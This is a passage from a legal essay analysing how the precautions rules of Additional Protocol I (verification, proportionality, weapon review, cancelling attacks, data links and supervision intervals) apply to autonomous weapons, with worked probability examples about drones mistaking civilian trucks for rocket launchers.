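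Nuclear planners have long feared this, since a first strike might destroy missiles on the ground within half an hour. The danger of automating the reply is also well known. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. A rule that launched missiles in self-defence on that signal would have started a nuclear war.

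On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it provides for no inspections, though software in a command bunker would be very hard to inspect anyway. It also covers only the decision, and a president who has eight minutes to act on a machine's warning controls little beyond that decision. The United States had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which included a promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it.

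The US Congress put part of this into law in December 2024. Under the defence authorisation act for 2025, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that positive human action is needed to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A statement of policy guides officials but carries no penalty, and a later Congress can replace it. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

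### Who plans or decides upon an attack

Once a war is under way, Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, choose weapons and methods carefully, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. With an autonomous weapon, it is not obvious who plans or decides upon the attack.

States disagreed about the phrase at the conference that negotiated the Protocol. Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically bear such duties. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, recalls the Swiss worry that vague wording would burden junior soldiers with their superiors' responsibility. Most delegations nevertheless wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. Under the British military manual, responsibility now depends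 on whether a person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out, so it can fall on anyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers this the dominant view among states.

On the British test, the commander who sent drones down the road decided upon the attack. So did a staff officer who was free to choose the search area, and a technician who chose how closely a vehicle had to match the target profile on that mission. A soldier who carried the drones to a field and pressed a button on orders probably did not. The engineer who wrote the recognition software years earlier is a harder case. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) describes a 2022 workshop where the 27 legal experts generally accepted that precautions in attack do not, on their face, concern a weapon's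 development. Jensen reads "those who plan or decide upon an attack" more broadly, to include people in research, production and review, and concludes that this leaves no accountability gap. That reading stretches the words a long way, since an engineer can hardly plan an attack in a war that has not begun.

Jensen also borrows an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof to show that responsibility is already spread among many people. An F-16 pilot flies to a target in bad weather and cannot see it. The pilot relies on the staff who approved the target, the aircraft's computer, which suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb's own guidance. The pilot never gathers intelligence or analyses the law. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the person who verifies the target. But it is less useful for defending autonomous weapons, because the staff had examined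 that particular target before the pilot took off, whereas nobody has examined the particular vehicle that drones select from those on a road.

### What they must verify

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires planners to do "everything feasible to verify that the objectives to be attacked" are military and that no rule of the Protocol prohibits attacking them. Sari breaks this duty into four steps. The attacker gathers information about the possible target, assesses how reliable the information is, and decides whether the target is legally a military objective. Finally, the attacker confirms that the object about to be struck is the one the information concerns, a step Sari calls individuation.

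One step can fail even when the others are done correctly. For example, staff may correctly identify a building as a military headquarters but bomb it after the headquarters has moved out. The British manual therefore requires forces to review target lists constantly, and under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, a target's place on an approved list is not sufficient verification.

These steps can fail even when a human makes the final choice. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) relates a strike on a school in Minab to the duty to verify. It reports that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and that US officials confirmed AI had processed intelligence and helped analysts identify possible targets. Such tools only advise, but they can still contribute to attacks on civilians mistaken for targets, as Wolf observes in *Applying Precautions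 in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*.

Attackers do not have to be certain. An early draft would have obliged them to "ensure" that targets were military, but the United Kingdom objected that this was unrealistic, and the negotiators settled for what is feasible. An army may take into account the danger to its own scouts and the other demands on its reconnaissance aircraft. How much doubt it may accept is disputed:

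| Source | When an attack may go ahead |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Even slight doubt requires the attacker to seek more information |
| France, Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is military |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | No substantial doubt |
| United States | Honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |

Sari, who collected these positions, thinks the certainty required should depend on how much the attack would achieve and how much harm a mistake would do, rather than on one fixed threshold. A commander could then accept more doubt about a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city than about a parked supply truck. This approach is better suited to a person who can weigh each case as it comes than to a weapon with a confidence threshold set before launch.

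### A category of targets or each target

Suppose intelligence officers establish that every vehicle of a certain type is a rocket launcher, and that rocket launchers are military objectives. A commander then plans to send a drone to search for such vehicles. If verifying the category is enough to verify the drone's targets, the commander can finish verification before launch and leave, but if each vehicle must be verified, some verification remains to be done after launch.

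In August 2026 the Lieber Institute, a research centre on the law of war at the US military academy, published Sari's *Target Selection by Machines*, which sets out the case for verifying each target. The article starts from the treaty's phrase "the objectives to be attacked", which refers to particular things. Knowing that rocket launchers are military does not settle whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van. The ICRC's draft rules of 1958 had already separated these questions, requiring both that a target belong to a category of military importance and that the attacker identify it.

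Courts have also looked at particular targets. In the Strugar case, on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether credible intelligence supported the attack on that target, and found none. In Dragomir Milošević's case, the appeals judges refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful. None of these cases involved autonomous weapons, but they make it hard to argue that the law has required only a sound judgement about a category.

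Sari concludes from this that a weapon that selects its own target carries out the last step of verification itself, after launch, so the operator cannot complete the duty to verify at activation. With the Harpy, the munition that hunts radars, people decide that hostile radars are military objectives, compile a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The weapon then detects a signal, compares it with the library and selects the radar it will hit, and it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The Israeli SPICE-250 bomb leaves more to the machine. It learns in advance what types of target look like, then compares these patterns with its camera images. The patterns are only stand-ins for what matters in law, since a vehicle's outline does not make it a military objective.

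The ICRC rejects this division because it holds that machines may perform only technical tasks and that humans must judge lawfulness. It therefore wants the commander to judge every possible strike at activation. Sari objects that technical and legal tasks do not separate cleanly, since matching a vehicle to a profile is already part of the verification that the treaty demands. Sari adds that there is no particular vehicle to judge at activation, and that the ICRC says attackers must keep collecting and assessing information during an attack where feasible. If the attack begins at activation and nobody is watching, only the machine can do this. Sari concludes that, taken literally, the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a result the ICRC does not accept.

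The ICRC has a better reply than this suggests, because a commander can sometimes verify targets by excluding everything else. If the only large metal objects in a stretch of closed sea are enemy warships, the commander knows before launch that whatever triggers the weapon will be a warship, even though no particular ship has been picked out. This explains why the ICRC would confine such weapons to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians. Its position makes sense as a demand for conditions in which verifying the category also verifies each target in it. Where those conditions don't hold, as on a road full of traffic, Sari is right that someone or something must still check the individual vehicle.

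Supporters of verification by category start from another rule, which forbids attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective". Some experts at the 2022 workshop thought that this phrase could cover a class of objectives. Bruun and colleagues quote the United States as saying that a commander may use an autonomous function to engage specific targets that he or she "did not know of" when activating the weapon. In the US view, the commander need not know when and where the weapon will strike, provided it strikes only targets that match its programmed profile within a fixed area. Past practice supports this argument, because militaries have long fired homing weapons at enemies they had not individually identified. But the argument assumes that whatever matches the profile belongs to the category, which is what verification is supposed to establish.

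Sari sees three ways to design a machine that checks the individual vehicle. It can return control to a human before it strikes, which takes time and requires a radio link. It can make all the legal assessments itself, but it is widely agreed that current systems cannot assess proportionality. Or it can break off whenever a strike would raise a question it cannot handle, including any risk to civilian property. The third is technically the easiest, but a weapon that breaks off whenever there is a civilian building nearby may not be worth buying.

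These designs would be hardest to apply to people. A soldier may become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or falling unconscious, and the ICRC doubts that any profile can recognise all the ways this happens. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the law protects soldiers who express their surrender clearly, so a machine need only recognise the accepted signs, such as raised hands and dropped weapons. It adds that a pilot overhead is not expected to notice every wounded soldier either. That standard is reasonable for a pilot, but less so for a small drone that flies close enough to capture a wound on camera and lacks only the ability to interpret it. The issue is already a practical one. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok* discusses a New Scientist report that Ukraine tested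 fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in mid-2024. The head of a Ukrainian drone company disclosed the tests two years later.

### What they must weigh

Planners must also compare the civilian harm they expect with the military advantage they anticipate. Both depend on which target the weapon hits, and where. Destroying a launcher beside a hospital brings the same advantage as destroying an identical one in a forest, but endangers far more civilians. A commander who knows only that the drones will find launchers somewhere in a district cannot make this comparison for each strike. According to the ICRC, the commander must then be satisfied that even the worst strike the drones might carry out would be proportionate.

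The commander can set limits in advance so that even the worst strike would be tolerable. A small warhead limits the harm near each target, and a ban on strikes within 300 metres of any building prevents many of the worst cases. If the district contains a hospital whose generators stand beside the road, the commander can exclude that stretch of road. But such limits are only a substitute for a judgement about proportionality, because they stay the same even if the war changes and destroying a launcher no longer offers much advantage.

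Military advantage is also harder to assess when a weapon can strike many times. Several states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, hold that advantage should be assessed for an attack as a whole rather than for its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes belong together. If drones destroy radars so that aircraft can break through an air-defence system, destroying each radar brings more advantage than it would on its own. If the drones hunt for any military vehicle they can find, the commander must weigh each strike separately. Otherwise the advantage from one strike could be used to excuse a later one that gains nothing and kills many civilians.

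The remaining duty, on the choice of weapons, limits how far a commander can plead ignorance. An autonomous weapon may make it impossible to verify a target properly or to warn civilians. The ICRC argues that this is no excuse if another available weapon would have allowed these precautions, and that the law may then require the commander to use that weapon. The duty can also favour autonomous weapons. If the only alternative is an artillery barrage, a drone that recognises launchers but occasionally makes mistakes may be the more careful choice.

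### How much one decision can cover

A commander can order one strike on one building, or activate a weapon that finds and attacks targets across a province for a month. Somewhere between the two, activation changes from a decision about a particular attack into a policy of attacking whatever the weapon finds. The law does not define that point, and it sets no maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes.

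The definition of an attack could supply a limit, but states do not agree on it. The United States has argued that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon may not be an attack. Some experts at the 2022 workshop answered that every shot is an attack. Each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions, so a broad definition lets one assessment cover many strikes. According to Bruun and colleagues, an attack could plausibly begin as early as when the activated weapon starts comparing what it senses with its target profile, or as late as when it applies force.

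Even a broad definition of an attack has boundaries. Article 51(5)(a) forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. The ICRC adds that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Using a weapon that patrols a city until it runs out of ammunition is hard to reconcile with either requirement.

How long the commander's information stays accurate is a better test than the number of strikes. Before launch, the commander judged that the road carried mostly military traffic, that the market was closed and that destroying trucks would delay an enemy advance. The decision covers the drones' strikes for as long as those judgements can reasonably be expected to hold. If the market opens at eight, a decision made at six cannot justify a strike at nine unless the commander took the market into account. In open sea, the same decision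 might remain valid for days. Several experts at the workshop similarly held that human judgements must be reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. Germany has instead stressed whether the user has sufficient assurance that the weapon will act foreseeably.

Under this test, the limits on time, area and number of strikes depend on one another. A system may cover a large area for a few minutes, or patrol for a long time if the area is small and well known. The limit on strikes also caps the harm from a mistaken judgement. The UN drafts would likewise have states limit time and area, but they don't specify figures.

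### An example with launchers and trucks

An invented example shows why these limits matter. A commander sends drones to destroy rocket launchers in an area that contains 12 launchers and 600 civilian trucks. In tests, the drones recognised 95 per cent of launchers and mistook 1 per cent of trucks for launchers. Suppose the drones examine each vehicle once and strike every one they identify as a launcher.

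On average, they will strike 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 launchers and 0.01 × 600 = 6 civilian trucks. So 6 of every 17.4 strikes, or about 34 per cent, will hit civilian trucks. This share is high even though both test results sound excellent, because there are fifty times as many civilian trucks as launchers and the 1 per cent error rate applies to every truck.

Changing one condition at a time shows which limits help:

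| Condition | Launchers struck | Civilian trucks struck | Civilian share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 11.4 | 6 | 34% |
| Drones recognise 99% of launchers | 11.9 | 6 | 34% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 11.4 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Stricter matching: 80% detection, 0.2% false alarms | 9.6 | 1.2 | 11% |
| Half the area, with the same mix of vehicles | 5.7 | 3 | 34% |
| Area around the launch sites only: 10 launchers, 50 trucks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
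| Twice the time, while another 600 trucks pass through | 11.4 | 12 | 51% |
| Nine launchers have left before the drones arrive | 2.9 | 6 | 68% |
| No more than five strikes, in random order | 3.3 | 1.7 | 34% |

A higher detection rate hardly changes the share of strikes that hit launchers, although it is the figure a manufacturer is most likely to advertise. Reducing false alarms raises that share a great deal. Shrinking the area helps only if it excludes a larger proportion of the trucks than of the launchers, so simply halving the area halves both the harm and the benefit. A cap on strikes also limits the number of dead without making any single strike more likely to hit the right target.

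The risk to civilians grows as the operation continues, because there are only so many launchers to find while trucks keep arriving. Once the drones have destroyed the launchers they can recognise, every further match is a civilian truck. Examining the same trucks repeatedly also leads to more mistaken strikes. If the drones examined each truck ten times and their errors were independent, they would strike about 57 of the 600. Real errors are not independent, since a truck that resembles a launcher will probably resemble one every time, so the true figure would be lower than that but still above six. A commander who expects 12 launchers therefore has good reason to end the operation after about 12 strikes.

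The dispute over categories also affects whether the commander in this example has verified the targets. If it is enough to establish that launchers are military objectives, the commander has done so, and the six trucks are regrettable errors. If the commander must verify each target, a match gives only about a 66 per cent probability that the vehicle is a launcher. That meets Norway's standard of "more likely than not", but it is hard to call it the reasonable certainty that France and Spain require. Once nine of the launchers have left, the probability falls to 32 per cent and the operation fails even Norway's standard, although the drones and their settings are the same.

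The ICRC would forbid the operation because it considers activating a weapon against military vehicles indiscriminate where civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. On a strict reading, that excludes even the small area around the launch sites, where the chance of hitting at least one truck is still about 39 per cent. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, however, argues that a similar attack, using an anti-tank weapon that may strike civilian construction vehicles, may still be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no available weapon is more discriminating and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage.

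That argument moves too quickly from distinction to proportionality. The proportionality rule concerns civilians who are harmed in an attack on a military objective, such as a family living next to a launcher. Here, the drones have mistaken the drivers of the six trucks for the target itself. Weighing six trucks against eleven launchers makes sense only after the commander has done everything feasible to avoid such mistakes. The commander could restrict the drones to the launch sites, tighten the match threshold or fly at night, when fewer trucks are on the road. If none of that were possible and the launchers were about to fire on a city, the argument for accepting some risk of error would be much stronger.

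### Reviewing the weapon beforehand

The legal review is the obvious source for the two error rates the commander needs. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be prohibited in some or all circumstances. Although the duty is not customary law, many states treat such reviews as good practice, as Bruun and colleagues note. The United States has its own review procedure.

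Reviewers must reject a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The experts in Stockholm agreed that this would cover a weapon that attacks everything that moves. They disagreed about weapons that keep learning after deployment. Some considered them unlawful however they are used, because the user can no longer predict what they will do. Others thought that learning could make a weapon more reliable if the state had tested its ability to learn beforehand. The ICRC requires a new review whenever learning or an update changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. If the software changed every week, the state would have to either review the weapon very frequently or freeze its recognition system between reviews.

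Jensen relies heavily on these reviews. In Jensen's view, the law requires that the rules be applied correctly, not that a human apply them, and a state may not field a weapon that cannot take the required precautions. A review can establish that drones mistake 1 per cent of trucks for launchers on a test range, but not how many trucks will be on a particular road on a particular morning. In the example, that number determines whether the drones are mostly right or mostly wrong. The weapon may also perform worse in the field than on the test range. A false-alarm rate measured among parked trucks in a desert may be a poor guide to its performance among muddy trucks under trees, or against an enemy who has learned to disguise launchers as trucks.

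The review and the commander's decision therefore depend on each other. Reviewers can state the error rates, the conditions in which they measured them and the types of place where nobody should use the weapon. The commander has to find out whether conditions on today's road are similar and how much civilian traffic it carries. A commander who is told only that lawyers have approved the drones lacks the figures needed to judge the launch.

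## The duty to watch an attack and call it off

Two rules in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I still apply after the commander has launched the drones. Paragraph 1 requires constant care, and paragraph 2(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it "becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful or that the target has special protection, as a hospital does. Neither rule mentions watching, so whether the commander on the road may close the screen depends on whether either one implies a duty to watch.

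### Constant care

Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that the paragraph on constant care can create duties of its own because it applies where the detailed rules that follow it do not. Those rules apply to attacks, whereas constant care applies to "military operations", which also include troop movements, manoeuvres and other activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. Many people instead read the paragraph as a preamble that acquires legal force only through the detailed rules.

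A drone that has circled for three hours without finding a target has done no violence. On the view that an attack begins only when the drone matches something to its target profile, the rules on attacks don't apply to those three hours. But the flight is still a military operation, so the commander owes constant care.

It is less clear what the commander must do to show such care. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the UN's disarmament research institute consulted officials and scholars in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (Afina, 2025) reports that they still disagreed about what constant care means for autonomous weapons. Some argued that a system able to select and attack people without any human oversight would breach the duty. Others thought that legality depended on the setting, as it does with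 any weapon. The participants also offered examples of good practice, without agreeing that the law requires them. These included continuously monitoring the surroundings, the target and the weapon's performance, and giving the commander a way to suspend or cancel the attack.

### Cancelling or suspending an attack

The duties on planning bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the law doesn't specify who must cancel one. Quéguiner concludes that the duty to cancel binds every member of the armed forces who learns something new, including the pilot or tank driver who carries out someone else's plan. Orders issued in advance therefore always remain subject to cancellation.

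Two episodes from NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 show how the rule applies. On 14 April, after several strikes on a convoy, NATO planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large groups. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. When it found civilian vehicles among the military ones, they cancelled all further attacks. Quéguiner adds that the planners may still be liable for the first strikes, since they should have had these doubts earlier. In the other episode, a pilot who had already launched a weapon at a radar site noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods. The duty can therefore apply even after launch, if someone can still redirect the weapon.

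In both cases someone was paying attention. If the planners had turned to other work after the first wave, they would have had no doubts to act on.

Customary law words the duty slightly differently from the treaty, which simply requires that the attack stop. As the ICRC states the customary rule, a party must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack once the problem becomes apparent. A force that sends a recall order and finds the link jammed has a better defence under this wording, but one that removed the receiver beforehand can hardly claim to have done everything feasible.

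The customary rules matter most for states outside the Protocol. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) notes that several of these states, including Iran and Iraq, are often involved in such warfare. The same customary precautions apply in civil wars, for which the treaties contain no rules on precautions. The experts who drafted a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare agreed, although they were slower than the ICRC to recognise a rule as customary. But Sassòli and Quintin decline to affirm a customary rule that clearly conflicts with what warring parties do. Armies have long fired weapons they cannot recall, which limits how broadly the duty to cancel an attack can be read.

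### Whether a force may choose not to know

Lawyers can read "becomes apparent" narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, the duty to call off an attack arises only when someone happens to learn that the attack is unlawful, so a force may use fire-and-forget weapons, which need no guidance or attention after launch. On the wide reading, a force must also keep the means of finding out whether an attack is unlawful, where this is feasible.

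The wording supports the narrow reading. Where the drafters wanted attackers to seek out information, they required those who plan the attack to "do everything feasible to verify". In the rule on cancelling, they wrote only of what "becomes apparent". The narrow reading also fits the ordinary use of artillery, since a gun crew cannot call back a shell. And it helps a military deliver force with as little risk as possible to its own troops, because a crew that has to stay within radio range and transmit is easier to find and kill. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) invokes that interest in limiting risk to troops against a ban on autonomous weapons.

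The main argument for the wide reading is that the narrow one gives commanders a reason not to watch. Under the narrow reading, a commander who sees a bus must stop the attack, but one who has closed the screen may let it continue. The ICRC wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack where feasible, and it infers from the duty to cancel that advance instructions are not enough. Diakonia similarly advises that a party cannot rely solely on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

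Quéguiner uses the phrase "wilful blindness" about an easier case, in which a tank driver with orders to destroy a bridge sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver may not simply assume that the planners had taken them into account. This example shows that soldiers may not ignore what they already know, but it doesn't establish a duty to find out more.

A stronger argument for the wide reading is that someone has to attend to what happens while the drones are searching, whenever the attack is taken to begin. If it begins at activation, the hours of searching are part of the attack, and the duty to cancel covers them. If it begins only when a drone finds a match, those hours fall between the decision and the attack. Quéguiner, citing the scholar Jorge Urbina, holds that an attacker who lets time pass between the two must update the information and check that the target's character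 has not changed.

The wide reading is compatible with firing shells because it requires only what is feasible, and nobody can usefully reconsider a shell that lands forty seconds after firing. Missiles that fly for an hour without a data link are a better precedent for the narrow reading, because states have used them openly without treating the lack of a link as a breach. The most defensible version of the wide reading therefore requires a force to use whatever means it has of observing and intervening, and not to discard them without a good reason, but does not require a link in every weapon.

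States have not settled whether the law requires people to oversee an autonomous weapon throughout an attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) wrote that states still had to decide how far in advance people may make the assessments that IHL requires. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the Geneva talks, Robert in den Bosch, later asked governments whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise their judgement and control beforehand.

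### Cruise missiles, loitering munitions and long patrols

A subsonic cruise missile is a good test of the duty to cancel an attack because it needs about an hour to fly 800 kilometres, which is long enough for circumstances to change. It isn't an autonomous weapon system if people chose the building it will hit. On the narrow reading of the duty, the crew may stop paying attention to the missile after launch unless new information reaches them. On the wide reading, they may still fire a missile that they cannot redirect, provided they update their information until launch and have no suitable alternative. If they can redirect it and a reconnaissance drone is already over the target, someone should be watching the drone's pictures, because this takes little effort and could save lives.

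One version of the Harpy, a loitering munition that circles in search of radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Its users do not know which radar it will hit, so they have no single site to watch. On the narrow reading, they may rely entirely on their judgement before launch, as long as it reasonably covered all nine hours. On the wide reading, their duty also depends on what else they can do. Aircraft or troops may be able to watch the parts of the area where civilians are likely to appear, and a working link would let the users call the weapon off. If they can do neither, they can still program a shorter flight or a smaller search area.

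The two readings differ most over a patrol that lasts for days. Suppose a group of drones takes turns searching a border district for three days and attacks any rocket launcher it finds. On the narrow reading, a commander who learns nothing new never has a duty to stop the patrol, and the lawfulness of a strike on the third evening depends on the decision to launch. That is hard to reconcile with the duty to take constant care. The wide reading would require someone to check on the operation regularly, though not necessarily to watch every minute of it.

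Watching a patrol also involves checking whether the launchers are still worth attacking, as well as looking out for civilians. The launchers may lose their military importance, for example because the enemy has run out of rockets. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff caught up in daily tactical details can lose sight of the objectives, so that operations turn into "blind target servicing". A patrol that nobody reviews is especially prone to this, because the drones will keep attacking launchers even if destroying them no longer serves a purpose.

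### Whether the weapon's own checks are enough

A drone could look for people near a launcher just before it strikes and break off if it finds any. The treaty does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent, so one could argue that the drone's check satisfies the duty to cancel. The attack stops when it should, and the civilians are as safe as if a person had stopped it.

The ICRC does not accept that such features fulfil the duty on their own. It holds that only people should judge lawfulness, so it also wants them to decide whether the machine's processes are good enough for the particular attack. Bruun and colleagues found a less demanding position among states, which seem to agree that people may, within limits, rely on autonomous functions to help them take precautions.

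How far a commander can rely on a check depends on what could make the attack unlawful. If the only realistic danger is that a boat will come close to an enemy warship in open water, and the weapon reliably detects boats, the check may work as well as a human observer. It may even work better, because it happens in the last second before the strike, when an observer's picture may be several seconds old. In the district with the rocket launchers, however, the drone may detect a person standing beside a launcher but not a family in the cellar next door. It also cannot detect whether the enemy abandoned the launcher yesterday, in which case destroying it would achieve nothing.

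The check may also fail at the same time as the rest of the weapon. If mud on the lens makes a truck look like a launcher, the same mud may hide the passengers climbing out of it. The participants in Afina's consultations wanted armed forces to monitor the system itself for jamming, hostile interference and faulty sensors. A drone can detect some of these problems, but if a sensor wrongly shows an empty road with no sign of error, the drone has no reason to abort. A person who compares the sensor's data with another source may notice the error.

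A check built into the weapon therefore counts as a precaution. If two available weapons are otherwise equal, the duty to minimise civilian harm when choosing weapons favours the one with the check. But the check replaces human attention only for the dangers it can detect, so the commander has to find out what those are before relying on it.

### Feasibility and the missing data link

What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including humanitarian as well as military considerations, as the ICRC stresses. An army may take account of the danger to its crews, a shortage of radio frequencies and the need for its operators elsewhere. It must not treat every inconvenience as decisive, because it must also consider the lives that supervision could save.

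The standard also depends on what a force possesses. Quéguiner writes that states have no duty to buy the most precise guided bombs on the market, even if they can afford them, but that a force with such weapons in its arsenal must use them wherever practically possible. Danielle Infeld, however, argued in 1992 that nothing in the law of war regulates which weapon an attacker must use against a particular target, and a 1994 Australian military manual left the choice to the commander. Others object that it is unfair to hold a rich army to a higher standard than a poor one. Quéguiner replies that the law exists to protect civilians, and that "feasible" already allows for differences in technology.

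The same reasoning applies to data links. Suppose a unit has two equally effective kinds of drone, one with a working link and one without. If the commander chooses the drone without a link for no good reason and it hits a bus that an operator would have seen, the commander has breached Article 57(2)(a)(ii) even though nobody could call the drone back, because the breach was the choice of weapon at launch. The ICRC likewise argues that the law may require an attacker to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that prevents it.

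If the enemy is jamming every frequency, a link adds little and the commander may reasonably leave it out. Secrecy is a reason for a drone not to send video, because the enemy can detect the signal, but it doesn't justify leaving out a receiver for recall orders, since an antenna that only receives gives off no such signal. There may be other reasons to leave out a receiver, such as weight, cost or the risk that hackers will use it. A force that relies on these reasons should be able to show that it considered them and that they apply to the mission. Shielding commanders from responsibility is not a military reason to leave out the link.

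The case is harder when every drone the army owns lacks a link. Buying them probably does not in itself breach Article 57, since there is no general duty to buy better equipment. The duty of constant care is unlikely to cover the purchase either, because it applies to military operations, and buying drones years before a war is not one in the usual sense. A ministry can therefore reduce what will be feasible for its commanders long before any of them plans an attack. Participants in Afina's consultations proposed building fail-safe features into the weapons so that commanders could comply with the duty to cancel, and the ICRC holds that designers should enable users to monitor and deactivate them. Until states accept such a requirement, the commander must use another weapon, set narrower limits or, if no lawful way of using the drones remains, leave them on the ground.

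A force without a link to its drones still has a duty to watch by other means. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting, and most of that work does not rely on the weapon. The force may learn from a satellite, a reconnaissance aircraft or a soldier on a hill that refugees are entering the district. Headquarters cannot recall the drones already in the air, but it can hold back the next group and, if circumstances permit, warn the refugees.

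### How long an operation may run unwatched

The rocket launchers show what time does to a commander's assessment. Suppose that there are no civilians near a particular launcher when the drones take off, and that civilians then arrive at random at an average rate of 0.1 arrivals an hour, or one every ten hours. An arrival might be a shepherd or a whole busload of people. If arrivals are independent and the rate is steady, the chance of at least one is

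1 − e^(−rate × time).

The chance that civilians have arrived near a given launcher is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 per cent, after half an hour and 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 per cent, after six hours. The table also gives the chance that they have arrived near at least one of the 12 launchers, assuming arrivals at each are independent.

| Time since anyone last looked | Arrival near a given launcher | Arrival near at least one of 12 |
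|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% | 45% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 18% | 91% |
| 6 hours | 45% | 99.9% |
| 9 hours | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 days | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An arrival is as likely at one of 12 launchers in half an hour as at a single launcher in six hours. A commander who enlarges the search area therefore has to look more often to keep the overall risk the same.

These figures measure the chance that the commander's picture has gone out of date, not the chance that a strike will kill a civilian. If each visitor leaves after half an hour, the chance that someone is present never rises above about 5 per cent, but it reaches 45 per cent after six hours if the visitors are refugees who stay. The commander therefore needs to know whether people pass through the area or settle there. Even when someone is present, the strike may be lawful if the launcher is about to fire on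 a city and the expected harm is not excessive.

The rate at which civilians arrive may also change during the day. Suppose the drones take off at six and a market opens beside a launcher at eight, after which civilians arrive twice an hour on average. The chance that someone will have arrived is 18 per cent by eight and 89 per cent by nine. A single limit on flying time would not account for this change, because an hour without supervision is far more dangerous after eight than before.

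Elapsed time matters even on the narrow reading. The commander must not launch an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and a 45 per cent chance that civilians will arrive is high enough to count as expected. A commander who plans to stop watching for six hours must therefore judge the later strikes as if civilians may well be there. If those strikes would then be excessive, the commander has to shorten the flight or exclude that launcher before takeoff.

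On the wide reading, the commander can instead reduce the risk by looking again. If someone checks the launcher every half hour and stops the drones when civilians appear, the chance that civilians have arrived unnoticed since the last check never exceeds about 5 per cent. The longest interval between checks that keeps this risk within a limit p is −ln(1 − p) ÷ the arrival rate. For a limit of 5 per cent, the interval is 31 minutes at 0.1 arrivals an hour, about five hours at 0.01, and three minutes at one arrival an hour. The law doesn't set a value for p. A commander can reasonably accept more risk when the target is urgent or when checking would endanger a crew, and less when many people could die. If only one reconnaissance drone is available, it should usually go where civilians arrive most often.

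Commanders can also reduce the rate of arrivals. Afina records a suggestion that they ask civilian agencies to impose temporary curfews. If a curfew reduced arrivals to 0.01 an hour, the chance of one near a given launcher after six hours would fall from 45 to about 6 per cent. An onboard check that detected nine out of ten arrivals would also reduce the chance of an undetected arrival to about 6 per cent, but only if its errors were independent. If fog blocked the sensor for the whole flight, the drone would miss every arrival and the chance of an undetected one would return to 45 per cent.

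A patrol of several days is easiest to justify if the commander divides it into shorter periods. Before each period, someone would check the civilian traffic, the state of the drones and the value of the remaining targets, then decide whether to continue. The patrol might need a new decision every half hour near a village but only once a day in an empty desert. If nobody has looked for three days, someone has almost certainly come near any given launcher, and the commander can no longer rely on having found the area empty at the start.

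## Lost contact and the end of an operation

States made rules for unwatched weapons long before autonomous drones existed. Mines and torpedoes keep working after the people who released them have gone, and the treaties on them specify what must happen to a weapon once its owner no longer controls or watches it. Article 57 leaves this open.

### Sea mines and torpedoes

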